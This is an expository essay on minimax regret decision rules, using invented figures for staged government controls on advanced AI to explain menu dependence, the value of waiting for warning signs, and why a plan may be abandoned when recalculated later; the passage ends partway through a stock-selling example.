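# Staged strategies and dynamic inconsistency when AI policy is chosen by minimax regret

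## Minimax regret, menus and plans made in stages

Minimax regret is a rule for making decisions when decision-makers have no probabilities they trust or agree on. For each way the future might go, they work out how much worse each option would do than the best one available. They then choose the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. The rule comes from mid-twentieth-century statistics. Electricity network planners have used it since, and some economists recommend it for public policy in general.

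AI policy is an obvious candidate for minimax regret because experts disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced AI will be, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the odds. But AI policies tend to come in phases, with light measures first and stricter ones later if warning signs appear. A government that repeats the minimax regret calculation partway through may get an answer that contradicts its earlier plan, because of the way the rule measures regret.

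### The rule

A scenario is one complete way the future might go, with no probability attached. The menu is the set of options or plans against which the planner compares an option. Every option has a cost in every scenario, and the cost may include any kind of harm that the planner can put on a single scale. The benchmark for a scenario is the lowest cost that any option on the menu achieves there. An option's regret in that scenario is its own cost minus the benchmark. Write C(a, s) for the cost of option a in scenario s. Then:

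- benchmark: B(s) = the minimum of C(b, s) over all options b on the menu
- regret: R(a, s) = C(a, s) − B(s)
- maximum regret of a = the maximum of R(a, s) over all scenarios s

Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The statistician Leonard Savage adapted it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) from an earlier rule of Abraham Wald's, which ranks options by their worst outcome rather than by regret. The name is slightly misleading, and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) Savage preferred "loss", because "regret" suggests a feeling and a planner may never find out what the best option would have been.

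Planners turn to minimax regret under deep uncertainty, where people do not agree even on the basic facts of what may happen. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of home heating in Britain, which may move to hydrogen or to electric heat pumps. The outcome depends on government action, technology and public attitudes, and they see no reasonable way to assign it probabilities, but someone must still decide what to build. A public body whose decisions can make or lose particular firms a great deal of money must also avoid any suspicion of favouritism, and minimax regret gives it a clear-cut procedure. Britain's National Grid used the rule in the yearly decision on which network reinforcements to begin. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defends the rule on the separate ground that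 an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best achievable whatever happens.

Minimax regret still requires judgement, because planners must choose the scenarios. Anderson and Zachary point out that planners using this rule often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary short list of scenarios. They prove that when the decision is a single quantity, such as how much generating capacity to buy, and the costs are well behaved, at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many the planners list.

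### An invented example: controls on AI

The figures in this example are invented and the units are arbitrary. A government must decide whether to put controls on advanced AI over two stages. Controls cost 10 in the first stage and 40 in the second, and they prevent all harm while in force. In the dangerous scenario, going without controls causes harm of 40 in the first stage and 70 in the second. In the benign scenario, it causes none. Controls adopted in the first stage cannot be lifted, so a government that begins with them pays for both stages even if AI proves benign.

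Suppose the menu has two options, "control now" and "never control".

| Option | Cost if dangerous | Cost if benign | Regret if dangerous | Regret if benign | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control now | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Never control | 40 + 70 = 110 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Benchmark | 50 | 0 | | | |

The maximum regrets are 50 and 60, so a government that follows the rule controls now.

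Savage offered an interpretation of minimax regret that suits a divided government. He imagined a group, like a jury, whose members want the same things but disagree about probabilities. Each member expects some loss from any option other than his favourite, and the group chooses the option for which the largest of these losses is smallest. Suppose one adviser is certain that AI is dangerous and another is certain that it is benign. The worried adviser sees a loss of 60 in never controlling AI, and the relaxed one sees a loss of 50 in controlling it now. Between these two options, the rule selects controlling now. One worried adviser among a hundred relaxed ones has as much influence as fifty would. Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because it ignores how many members hold each view.

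He also thought the rule persuasive only where the remaining maximum regret is quite small compared with what the serious alternatives put at risk. Here the remaining maximum regret is 50, which is not small compared with 60. The case for controlling now is therefore weak, and the government has good reason to look for another option, such as waiting for a warning sign. Savage moved away from the rule, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day.

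### Expected cost and worst cost

The standard alternative in economics is expected utility. The decision-maker gives each scenario a probability and chooses the option with the best average result. If utility falls linearly with cost, this is the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that AI is dangerous. Controlling now has an expected cost of 50 whatever p is, and never controlling has an expected cost of 110p, so controls are worth adopting when p is above 50/110, or about 45 percent. A government whose members cannot agree on whether p is above 45 percent cannot use this method to choose.

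For a planner who averages over scenarios, ranking options by regret gives the same order as ranking them by cost. As Anderson and Zachary note, an option's expected regret is its expected cost minus the expected benchmark, which is the same for every option.

In the AI example, minimax regret makes the same choice as minimizing expected cost with even odds, which give 50 for controlling now and 55 for never controlling. But Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three scenarios in which no probabilities give the minimax regret choice the lowest expected cost. Option x costs 4, 3 and 3 in the three scenarios, option y costs 0, 5 and 2, and option z costs 5, 0 and 0. The benchmark is 0 throughout, so the rule picks x, with a maximum regret of 4 against 5 for the others. For x to have a lower expected cost than z, the first scenario must have a probability above three quarters. But then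 y's expected cost is below 1.25, while x's is above 3.75.

A planner can also avoid probabilities by minimising the worst cost, without comparing it to a benchmark. Controlling now is also the better choice under this rule, with a worst cost of 50 against 110 for never controlling. But costs that the planner cannot influence can easily change the choice. Suppose that a recession unconnected with AI added 200 to the cost of both options in the benign scenario. Controlling now would then have a worst cost of 250 and never controlling a worst cost of 200, so the planner would leave AI uncontrolled because of the recession. The regrets would not change, because the recession would also raise the benchmark by 200. Manski observes that the two rules are equivalent only in special cases, mainly when the best achievable result is the same in every scenario.

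Savage's more serious complaint was that minimising the worst loss can make evidence worthless, which matters for any policy that relies on warning signs. Suppose a man suspects that his ladder is defective. Replacing it costs him 1. If he uses it, he suffers an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 if it is defective, and does a job worth 1 if it is sound. If the ladder is defective, he loses at least 1 whatever he does, and any imperfect test leaves some chance of injury. So if he minimises the worst loss, he replaces the ladder however well it does in tests. Under minimax regret, replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, because he pays 1 when he could have gained 1, and a reasonably reliable test becomes worth heeding.

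The average difference in cost between minimax regret and minimising the worst cost may be modest. When Anderson and Zachary drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios, the average cost was about 0.329 under minimax regret and about 0.343 under the other rule.

### Menu dependence

An option's regret depends on the other options available, because the benchmark comes from the menu. In the next table, which is separate from the AI example, the planner first chooses between X and Y, and then Z becomes available.

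| Option | Cost in scenario 1 | Cost in scenario 2 | Maximum regret, menu of X and Y | Maximum regret, menu of X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Z | 2 | 20 | – | 16 |

The planner picks Y from the menu of X and Y. Z is then added to the menu. Nobody using the rule would pick Z, because it does very badly in scenario 2. But Z does well in scenario 1, so adding it lowers the benchmark there from 4 to 2 and raises Y's regret in that scenario from 5 to 7. X's maximum regret stays at 6 because it arises in scenario 2, so the planner now picks X. An added option can have this effect only if it does better than everything else on the menu in at least one scenario, because otherwise no benchmark changes.

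Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing an option nobody would choose should not change the choice among the rest. Removing an option can change preferences just as adding one can. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a regret minimiser is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of those three is removed, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. Such changes never occur under maxmin expected utility, which judges each action by its lowest expected payoff over a set of probabilities.

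Anderson and Zachary argue that this is widespread. They show that any option with the lowest cost on the menu in at least one scenario can be made the minimax regret choice by adding a new option with suitable costs. The problem also extends beyond rules that take the maximum regret. They prove that any reasonably smooth way of ranking options by their regrets either violates the principle or reduces to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner who wants a regret-based rule that differs from minimising expected cost therefore has to accept menu dependence.

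Interested parties can exploit this. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner can build any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z. When all three are available, the rule selects Y alone, with a maximum regret of 2. If Z's sponsor withdraws it, the rule selects X and Y together, with a maximum regret of 1. The firm behind X therefore has a reason to want Z withdrawn, even though the rule would not have selected Z.

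Savage knew the objection from the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrated it with a customer who, on seeing that the butcher has geese, asks for a duck instead of a chicken. He granted that this would be absurd if the rule were meant to find the best option, but replied that he offered it only as a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say what is best. The switch may even be natural for a group. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. Savage's reply is reasonable for a committee that chooses once, but less reassuring for a planner who must choose again later, when some of the options are no longer available.

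### A staged plan as a single option

So far each option has been a fixed course of action. A staged plan is a strategy fixed at the start that specifies what to do later for each thing the planner might observe. Savage argued that choosing such a plan is a single decision. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can decide at the start to break the sixth egg into the bowl and to have toast if it turns out to be rotten. That plan has one definite outcome if the egg is good and another if it is rotten, so it can have a row in the table like any other option.

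The same procedure works for AI policy. The planner takes one scenario, follows the plan through it stage by stage, using only the information that would be available at each stage, and adds up the costs. Repeating this for every other scenario completes the plan's row. The plan's regrets can then be calculated like those of any other option. Adding the plan can also lower the benchmark in a scenario, which changes the other options' regrets.

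When a warning sign sometimes misleads, the same level of danger may or may not produce it. Savage's general remedy for an incomplete list of possibilities was to split them more finely, so that each scenario specifies both how dangerous AI is and what the sign shows. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, follow the usual statistical practice of averaging a plan's results over the observations that each state of the world would tend to produce. They measure regret against the best plan available to someone who knew the true state from the outset.

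Savage thought no one could plan a whole life in this way, or even a picnic. The method works for problems small enough to write down. Within such a problem, he held, the person decides now, once and for all, and has nothing to wait for. The entries in a staged plan's row are therefore right only if the planner follows the plan when the later stage arrives.

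## When waiting and watching lowers maximum regret

So far the government has had two options, controls now or no controls ever. It could also leave AI uncontrolled in the first stage, watch for a warning sign, and impose controls in the second stage if the warning appears. Assume for now that it would follow this plan exactly.

### The staged plan in the table

Suppose first that there are three possible scenarios: AI is dangerous and the warning sign appears, AI is benign but the sign appears anyway, or AI is benign and no sign appears.

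If AI is dangerous, the plan costs 80: 40 from first-stage harm and 40 for second-stage controls. If AI is benign, the plan costs 40 after a false warning, for unnecessary controls, and nothing if no warning appears. Each cell of the table gives an option's cost, with its regret in brackets.

| Option | Dangerous, warning | Benign, false warning | Benign, no warning | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
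| Control now | 50 (0) | 50 (50) | 50 (50) | 50 |
| Never control | 110 (60) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 60 |
| Wait, then control if the warning appears | 80 (30) | 40 (40) | 0 (0) | 40 |
| Benchmark | 50 | 0 | 0 | |

The staged plan has a maximum regret of 40, which is lower than that of either controlling now or never controlling. It is a compromise for Savage's divided group. The worried adviser sees a loss of 30, and the relaxed one sees a loss of at most 40.

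The table leaves out plans that impose controls after silence. In these scenarios the sign is silent only when AI is benign, so controls after silence cost 40 and prevent nothing. Imposing controls in the second stage whatever the sign shows would also have a maximum regret of 40, because the false warning sets the maximum for both plans. But it would never cost less than the staged plan, and would cost 40 more when no warning appears. So in this table, postponing the controls lowers maximum regret from 50 to 40, and following the sign only saves money in a scenario that does not affect the maximum.

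### When a new option lowers maximum regret

Adding the staged plan doesn't change any benchmark, because the plan does worse than controlling now if AI is dangerous and at best ties with never controlling if AI is benign. The two original options therefore keep their maximum regrets of 50 and 60.

The same holds on any menu when a new option does not beat any existing benchmark. The smallest maximum regret on the larger menu is then the lower of the old smallest maximum and the new option's own maximum, so a planner can add any number of such options without raising it.

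Choosing a measure with side benefits may not lower maximum regret, even when those benefits look attractive. *Classical decision rules and adaptation to climate change* (Clarke 2008) compares a cheap measure that helps only in a climate catastrophe with a more expensive one that also benefits farming if no catastrophe comes. Either measure may fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheap measure costs 10, the more expensive one costs 11, and the farming benefit is worth 8. If no catastrophe comes, the regret is 10 for the cheap measure and 3 for the more expensive one. If a catastrophe comes and neither measure works, the regrets are 10 and 11. Minimax regret therefore selects the cheap measure, even though its regret is 7 higher if no catastrophe comes.

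If the new option does better than the benchmark in some scenario, every older option's regret rises in that scenario, and the smallest maximum regret may rise too. Suppose, as a variation on the AI example, that the government could also ban advanced AI. The loss from a ban is 20 if AI is dangerous, because the country gives up little of value, and 90 if AI is benign.

| Option | Cost if dangerous, warning | Cost if benign, false warning | Cost if benign, no warning | Maximum regret without the ban | Maximum regret with the ban |
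|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Never control | 110 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| Wait, then control if the warning appears | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Ban | 20 | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |

The ban lowers the benchmark for dangerous AI from 50 to 20. This raises the staged plan's regret in that case from 30 to 60, while controlling now keeps its maximum regret of 50, which occurs when AI is benign. The smallest maximum regret therefore rises from 40 to 50, and the government chooses to control now, although it does not want the ban and no option's outcomes have become worse. The smallest maximum regret can never rise by more than the largest drop in a benchmark, which here is 30.

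A fall in maximum regret is therefore clear evidence of improvement only if the benchmarks have not changed. The staged plan does lower maximum regret when regret is measured against the original menu's benchmarks.

### Warnings that fail to appear

The three scenarios omit the most worrying error, in which AI is dangerous and no warning appears. The staged plan then never imposes controls, so it costs 40 + 70 = 110, as much as never controlling, and has a regret of 60. If the government counts this as a fourth scenario, the plan's maximum regret is 60, and controlling now again has the lowest maximum regret of the three options, at 50.

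Imposing controls after silence can also be useful once a warning can be missed. Imposing controls in the second stage whatever the sign shows has a regret of 30 if AI is dangerous and 40 if it is benign, regardless of errors in the sign. A government that could choose this plan would prefer it to controlling now, and would delay controls for one stage without looking at the sign.

Giving each error its own scenario makes sense if the government knows nothing about how often the sign is wrong. But this approach treats a sign that misses danger once in a thousand times the same as one that misses it half the time, because both can miss. Making the sign more reliable therefore doesn't lower the plan's maximum regret unless the sign becomes perfect.

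The alternative, as in Lim and Park's method, is to average over the sign's errors while still refusing to put odds on danger itself. Let m be the miss rate, the share of dangerous cases in which no warning appears, and q the false-alarm rate, the share of benign cases in which one appears. The plan's average regret is then:

- if AI is dangerous: 30(1 − m) + 60m = 30 + 30m
- if AI is benign: 40q

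The benign figure cannot exceed 40, so the plan beats controlling now whenever 30 + 30m is below 50, that is, when the miss rate m is below two thirds. It beats never controlling unless the sign misses every time. It beats imposing controls in the second stage regardless of the sign only if the miss rate is below one third and the false-alarm rate is below 100 percent.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Average regret if dangerous | Average regret if benign | Maximum |
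|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 10% | 50% | 33 | 20 | 33 |
| 50% | 50% | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| 70% | 10% | 51 | 4 | 51 |

Here the sign does lower maximum regret. With a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, the plan's maximum regret is 33, against 40 for delaying controls without looking. False alarms determine the maximum only if they occur in more than three quarters of benign cases, so a government facing these losses should accept fairly frequent false alarms if that reduces misses. The choice depends on the size of the losses as well as the error rates, and Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, criticizes standard statistical tests for considering the chance of a wrong choice but ignoring the damage it does.

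Averaging assumes that the government knows the error rates and that they will hold in future. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the miss rate, because harmless systems are plentiful and there are few cases in which AI really was dangerous. A government that trusts only an upper limit on the miss rate can still use that limit to bound the plan's maximum regret. If it is confident that the sign misses at most half of dangerous cases, the maximum regret is at most 45, which is still below 50.

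### The value of keeping options open

Economists who weight outcomes by probability have a well-developed account of why waiting can be worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody could restore it afterwards. A planner who preserves the area today can still develop it later, so if news about its value is expected, preservation has an extra value that a calculation ignoring the news would miss. This is true even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about average results.

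Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion from plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average, and then decide as if that average were certain, make irreversible decisions too often.

The extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

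In the AI example, the irreversible action is adopting controls in the first stage. Suppose that dangerous and benign AI are equally likely and that the sign is always accurate. As before, the expected loss is 50 from controlling now and 55 from never controlling. Waiting and acting on the sign leads to a loss of 80 if AI is dangerous and 0 if it is benign, for an average of 40. If a government waited but could not see the sign, its best choice would be never to control, with an expected loss of 55. The quasi-option value is the difference of 15, which is what the information is worth to a government that has waited.

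The whole gain from being able to wait is smaller, at 10, because the best immediate decision costs 50 and waiting costs 40. Work on business investment associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck uses "option value" in a sense closer to this one. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two values are related. Quasi-option value measures the value of learning, given that the planner has kept the option open, and the Dixit–Pindyck value measures the net value of keeping it open. The two can favor different decisions. If the first-stage harm were 80 instead of 40, the sign would still be worth 15 to a government that had waited, but waiting would cost 60 on average, so the government should control now.

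Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay holds only if news arrives whatever the planner does, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". If the planner can learn only by acting, delay produces no news and the argument fails. Either case could apply to AI policy. Evidence of danger may accumulate while AI is uncontrolled, but if the controls include inspections, postponing them also postpones the inspectors' findings.

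A planner can sometimes act and learn at the same time by starting on a small scale. Manski imagines a school district where pupils complete on average 2.7 of the four years of high school, and where a new preparatory programme might bring the average to anything between 0 and 4. The maximum regret is 1.3 years if everyone stays on the old curriculum and 2.7 if everyone moves to the new programme. Enrolling 32.5 percent of pupils makes the regret equal in the programme's best and worst cases, and lowers the maximum to about 0.88. As the first pupils move through high school, the range of possible results narrows. The district recalculates for each new cohort, and in Manski's scenario the share enrolled rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent, while the maximum regret for each cohort falls to 0.72, 0.5, 0.21 and then zero.

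This works because one pupil's schooling has little effect on another's. Manski points out that carbon policy is different, since emissions anywhere affect the climate everywhere. A government could control some AI developers, leave others alone, and learn from the comparison, but this would keep losses small only if an uncontrolled developer could not harm everyone.

The original results on irreversibility concern all-or-nothing decisions, or benefits proportional to the amount of development. When the planner chooses how much to commit, more information does not always favour a smaller commitment, as the irreversibility effect would imply. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, and that it holds if information becomes more valuable as the planner's flexibility increases. The effect fails if people are very unwilling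 to accept lower consumption in one period in return for more in another.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible controls

The case for waiting rests on the cost of a commitment that the government cannot undo, but the harm that occurs while it waits may be just as permanent. Clarke, drawing on Robert Pindyck's work, describes this conflict in climate policy, where sunk costs are a reason to delay and start gently, while possible species extinctions are a reason to act sooner and more forcefully. Theory alone does not determine which reason is stronger.

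The AI example has both. The first-stage harm, h, has been 40 so far. In the three scenarios of the first table, the staged plan costs h + 40 if AI is dangerous, and its regret is then h − 10 as long as controlling now remains the lowest-cost option. Waiting beats controlling now if h is below 60. If h were 70, waiting would have a maximum regret of 60, and the government should control AI now. Later measures cannot undo the first-stage harm, and a larger h strengthens the case for early action.

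Suppose the harm is still 40, but the government can lift early controls at no cost. To isolate the effect of this change, suppose also that the sign never errs. Controlling now and lifting the controls if no warning appears costs 50 if AI is dangerous and 10 if it is benign, so the maximum regret is 10. The maximum regret is 30 for waiting and 50 for permanent early controls. Waiting is therefore better than permanent early controls but worse than controls the government can lift. The argument for delay depends largely on early controls being impossible to repeal, and a sunset clause might solve that problem better than delay would.

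A false warning reduces this advantage because the government would keep the early controls in place and incur the full 50. If it treats a false warning as a separate scenario, temporary early controls have the same maximum regret as permanent ones.

Side benefits weaken the case for delay in another way. Clarke notes that a measure with some return whatever happens has a smaller sunk cost, so adopting it early risks less.

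He also offers a two-period model based on land use in Australia's Murray–Darling river basin. A planner must decide how much farmland to turn over to wildlife before knowing whether climate change will be severe. In the model, a severe change makes a smaller conservation area optimal. The planner can convert a small area, at cost x, and extend it later, at cost y, if the climate stays mild. Or the planner can convert the larger area at once, at cost x + y, and pay a further r to return some of it to farming if the climate turns severe. The planner discounts later costs by a factor β below 1, so starting small costs at most x + βy and starting large costs at most x + y + βr.

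Clarke concludes that the planner should start small under both minimax and minimax regret. But with these costs, starting small is cheaper whichever climate occurs, so the planner hardly needs a rule for decisions under uncertainty. This is because the model includes the cost of changing land use but not any loss from having too little habitat in the meantime. The same omission in the AI example would mean setting the first-stage harm to zero.

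### How much staged options have helped in climate and flood studies

Van der Pol, Gabbert and colleagues (2017), in *A Minimax Regret Analysis of Flood Risk Management Strategies Under Climate Change*, apply minimax regret to staged decisions. Their planner chooses the height of a dike and how much to build on the floodplain, and can change these investments after learning more about sea levels or river flows. The method compares plans across "learning scenarios", which specify both how the climate develops and what the planner will learn. Being able to revise the plan later changes which investment is best today, and the adaptive solutions appear more robust than those from a conventional minimax regret analysis. The model is conceptual, so it is better evidence for the reasoning than for how much a real flood authority would gain.

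Other studies compare adaptive and fixed policies by different measures. *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (1996), a RAND Corporation study, tested two fixed climate policies, "Do-a-Little" and "Emissions-Stabilization". Each did well when the estimates behind it were right but could fail badly when they were wrong. An adaptive strategy avoided the large errors by correcting course.

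The most detailed figures come from Marangoni, Lamontagne and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive mitigation strategies hedge against extreme climate futures*. They ran DICE, a standard model of the world economy and climate, in five-year steps from 2015 to 2250. The fixed strategies set a schedule of emission cuts in advance, while the adaptive ones set a formula in advance that calculates each period's cuts from the latest temperature and its recent change. Emission cuts could grow by at most four percentage points a year, and the world could not relax them before it became carbon neutral.

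For the same expected warming above 2°C, an adaptive strategy had a 50 percent chance of lowering the peak cost of mitigation by 0.1 percent of GDP and a 25 percent chance of lowering it by 0.7 percent. For the same expected spending, it reduced the chance of exceeding 3°C by a quarter and the chance of exceeding 4°C by half.

Marangoni and colleagues then tested ten pairs of strategies with matching budgets under other assumptions about how strongly the climate responds and how much damage warming does. Where both were high, adaptive strategies avoided losses of up to 10 percent of today's consumption, and they helped most when the budget was small. Where the climate responded weakly, they helped mainly by reducing spending on mitigation. With the largest possible cuts or none at all, temperature readings made almost no difference.

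They call the gap between a fixed strategy and its adaptive counterpart "the regret of not adapting", and measure it at the 95th percentile of damage costs. This measure compares a strategy with one alternative, whereas minimax regret compares it with the best option in each scenario. The 10 percent figure therefore shows that staged strategies can prevent very bad outcomes, but not how far they lower maximum regret. The simulations also assume that the planner observes temperatures and emission cuts perfectly.

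Noise in the readings may matter less than expected. *The Impacts of Climate Variability on Near-Term Policy Choices* (Lempert 2000) found that adaptive strategies remained preferable to fixed ones even when natural climate variation was very large. The most robust strategies responded to small changes in the cost of cutting emissions, but only to large changes in observed damage.

Romero-Wilcock and Wieners (2026), in *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity*, found much less benefit from adaptive policy. They used a model that simulates individual economic actors to compare policymakers who revise their estimates of how strongly the climate responds with policymakers who do not, under five mixes of policy instruments. The choice of instruments was vital, but revising estimates mattered very little unless the climate was in fact very sensitive. This is partly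 consistent with the results of Marangoni and colleagues, who also found the largest reductions in damage where the climate responded strongly. Those reductions would matter to a planner using minimax regret if the largest regret occurs in such futures, but not if it comes from spending too much in a mild one.

Marangoni and colleagues simulate a planner who chooses a formula at the start and uses it to set every later emission cut. The planner never recalculates the formula when new temperatures arrive. They leave the effects of recalculating it to future research.

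## Why the planner may abandon the plan when the sign appears

The government in the AI example chose the staged plan because the plan's maximum regret was 40, compared with 50 for controlling now and 60 for never controlling. It left AI uncontrolled in the first stage, and the warning has now appeared. Under the plan, it should impose controls. Suppose its analysts first repeat the minimax regret calculation with the remaining options.

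### The calculation after the warning

The warning rules out the scenario in which AI is benign and no sign appears. For the government, controlling AI from the first stage is now a forgone option, meaning one that was open at the start but that earlier choices or the passage of time have closed. The table gives total costs over both stages, with regrets in brackets.

| Option | Dangerous, warning | Benign, false warning | Maximum regret |
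|---|---|---|---|
| Control in the second stage | 80 (0) | 40 (40) | 40 |
| Leave AI uncontrolled | 110 (30) | 0 (0) | 30 |
| Benchmark | 80 | 0 | |

The government now prefers to leave AI uncontrolled. The table's costs for the scenario where AI is dangerous include 40 of first-stage harm that has already occurred. Excluding that harm would not change this preference, because both costs in that scenario would fall by 40, from 80 and 110 to 40 and 70, and the regrets would stay the same.

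A planner is called naive if it repeats the calculation at each stage without foreseeing that it will change course. This naive government does nothing whether or not the sign appears. In effect, it has chosen never to control AI, the option with the highest maximum regret of the original three. Controlling AI at once would have been better by the government's original test.

The plan lacks dynamic consistency, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best at every later stage it reaches. The problem also affects planners who guard against the worst cost instead of the worst regret. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) examines it for decisions about how much stock to order, where a policy that looked optimal at the start may not look optimal if the planner redoes the minimax calculation later.

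### How the benchmark moves

At the start, the benchmark for dangerous AI was 50, the cost of controlling immediately. Never controlling cost 110, so inaction had a maximum regret of 60, compared with 40 for responding to a false warning. After the first stage, its harm has already occurred, and the benchmark rises to 80, the cost of late controls. The maximum regret of inaction therefore falls to 30. Responding to a false warning still costs 40, so action now has the larger maximum regret.

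Both before and after the warning, late controls lead to a loss 30 lower than inaction if AI is dangerous and 40 higher if it is benign. The higher benchmark reduces both options' regrets by 30 in the dangerous scenario. This would not affect the choice of a planner who averaged regrets, but it matters to one who looks at the maximum, because inaction has its largest regret in that scenario and late control does not.

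If the government kept "control now" as a benchmark, although it could no longer choose it, it would follow the plan:

| Option | Regret if dangerous | Regret if benign | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control in the second stage | 80 − 50 = 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Leave AI uncontrolled | 110 − 50 = 60 | 0 | 60 |

The reversal occurs for a range of harms, not just the 70 used so far. Let H be the second-stage harm from uncontrolled dangerous AI. At the start, never controlling has a maximum regret of H − 10 and the staged plan has one of 40, so the government prefers the plan whenever H is above 50. After the warning, not controlling has a regret of H − 40 if AI is dangerous, and controlling has a regret of 40 if it is benign, so the government imposes controls only if H is above 80. If H is between 50 and 80, the government plans to impose controls after a warning but does not impose them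 when the warning comes.

More generally, let k be the regret that waiting has already caused in the dangerous scenario, s the amount that late controls can still save there, and c the loss from a false alarm. If the staged plan was best at the start, the naive government drops it when c is greater than s. Had it kept the forgone option as a benchmark, it would have compared c with k + s instead. In the example, k and s are both 30 and c is 40, so the government drops a plan that it would have kept with the benchmark. The naive government ignores the losses that waiting has already caused, even when they are large.

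### When only the menu shrinks

Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, identifies the arrival of information and changes in the available options as two possible sources of inconsistency. Both occurred in the AI example, but we can separate them by making one change at a time.

Suppose the first stage has ended but the government has not yet looked at the sign. All three scenarios are still possible, and the only change is that the government can no longer choose "control now". Across the scenarios, the staged plan has regrets of 0, 40 and 0, and never controlling has regrets of 30, 0 and 0. Never controlling has the smaller maximum regret, so this change alone makes the government abandon the plan before it sees any warning. If the warning appears while "control now" remains as a benchmark, the maximum regret is 40 for acting and 60 for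 not acting, so the government acts.

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, illustrate the effect with a student who has an exam in two days and learns nothing new about it in the meantime. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be easy or hard. Studying on both days is worthwhile only if the exam is hard, because she then does much better than her classmates. Never studying also hurts her only if the exam is hard. Halpern and Leung use symbols for the payoffs, and the following numbers satisfy their conditions. Higher payoffs are better here, so regret is the best available payoff minus the student's own.

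| Plan | Payoff if easy | Payoff if hard | Maximum regret today | Maximum regret tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 5 | 4 | – |
| Play, then study | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The student decides to play today and study tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she can no longer study on both days, so the best available payoff in a hard exam falls from 5 to 2. The maximum regret is now 2 for studying and 1 for playing, so she plays again. If she still counted studying on both days as an option when calculating regret, the maximum would be 3 for studying and 4 for playing, and she would study.

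Halpern and Leung offer this as an explanation of procrastination, which standard decision theory has trouble explaining when people learn nothing from one day to the next. They also prove that a planner who keeps the original menu as the benchmark, and receives no information, never has such a reversal. Each plan's maximum regret stays the same, so the plan with the smallest maximum is still the choice as long as it is possible, even if some other plans no longer are.

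*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) describes a diner who is allergic to either MSG or basil but does not know which. The Italian restaurant uses basil in everything. The Chinese restaurant serves stir-fry with MSG and plain rice, which is safe but dull. At the start, the plan with the lowest maximum regret is to go to the Chinese restaurant and order rice. Once the diner is there, Italian food is no longer an option, and stir-fry has a maximum regret of 2, compared with 3 for rice. The diner therefore orders the stir-fry and risks an allergic reaction that the original plan would have avoided.

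The later calculation is not obviously the mistaken one. Many decision theorists are consequentialists in the sense that they think only the options still open should matter. On this view, a government deciding today should compare what controls will cost with what they can still prevent, and should not impose them merely because an earlier policy would have been better. Hayashi adopts this view and adds that planners cannot worry about being wrong for not choosing an option they did not have.

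Halpern and Leung reply that people do compare their position with what might have been, as when someone considering a new job thinks about a career path not taken years ago. They also show that ignoring forgone options makes some reversals unavoidable. To restate their argument, suppose one government could have controlled AI in the first stage and another had no legal power to do so. The first starts with the staged plan, which has a maximum regret of 40. The second starts with never controlling, which has a maximum regret of 30 because "control now" was never an option. After a warning, both face the same two options with the same costs. If they consider only those options, they must make the same choice, so one of them must depart from its original plan.

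### When information arrives as well

In Hayashi's second example, an investor holds a stock that he can sell now, after one period or after two. In the first period, the price rises by 5 or falls by 7. After a rise, it either rises by another 14 or falls by 4. After a fall, it either rises by 11 or falls by another 9. Once he sells, his payoff is fixed. The table shows each plan's gain or loss relative to selling at the start.

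| Plan | Rise, rise | Rise, fall | Fall, rise | Fall, fall | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold throughout | 19 | 1 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Hold, but sell after a first fall | 19 | 1 | −7 | −7 | 11 |
| Hold, but sell after a first rise | 5 | 5 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Sell after one period | 5 | 5 | −7 | −7 | 14 |
| Sell at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

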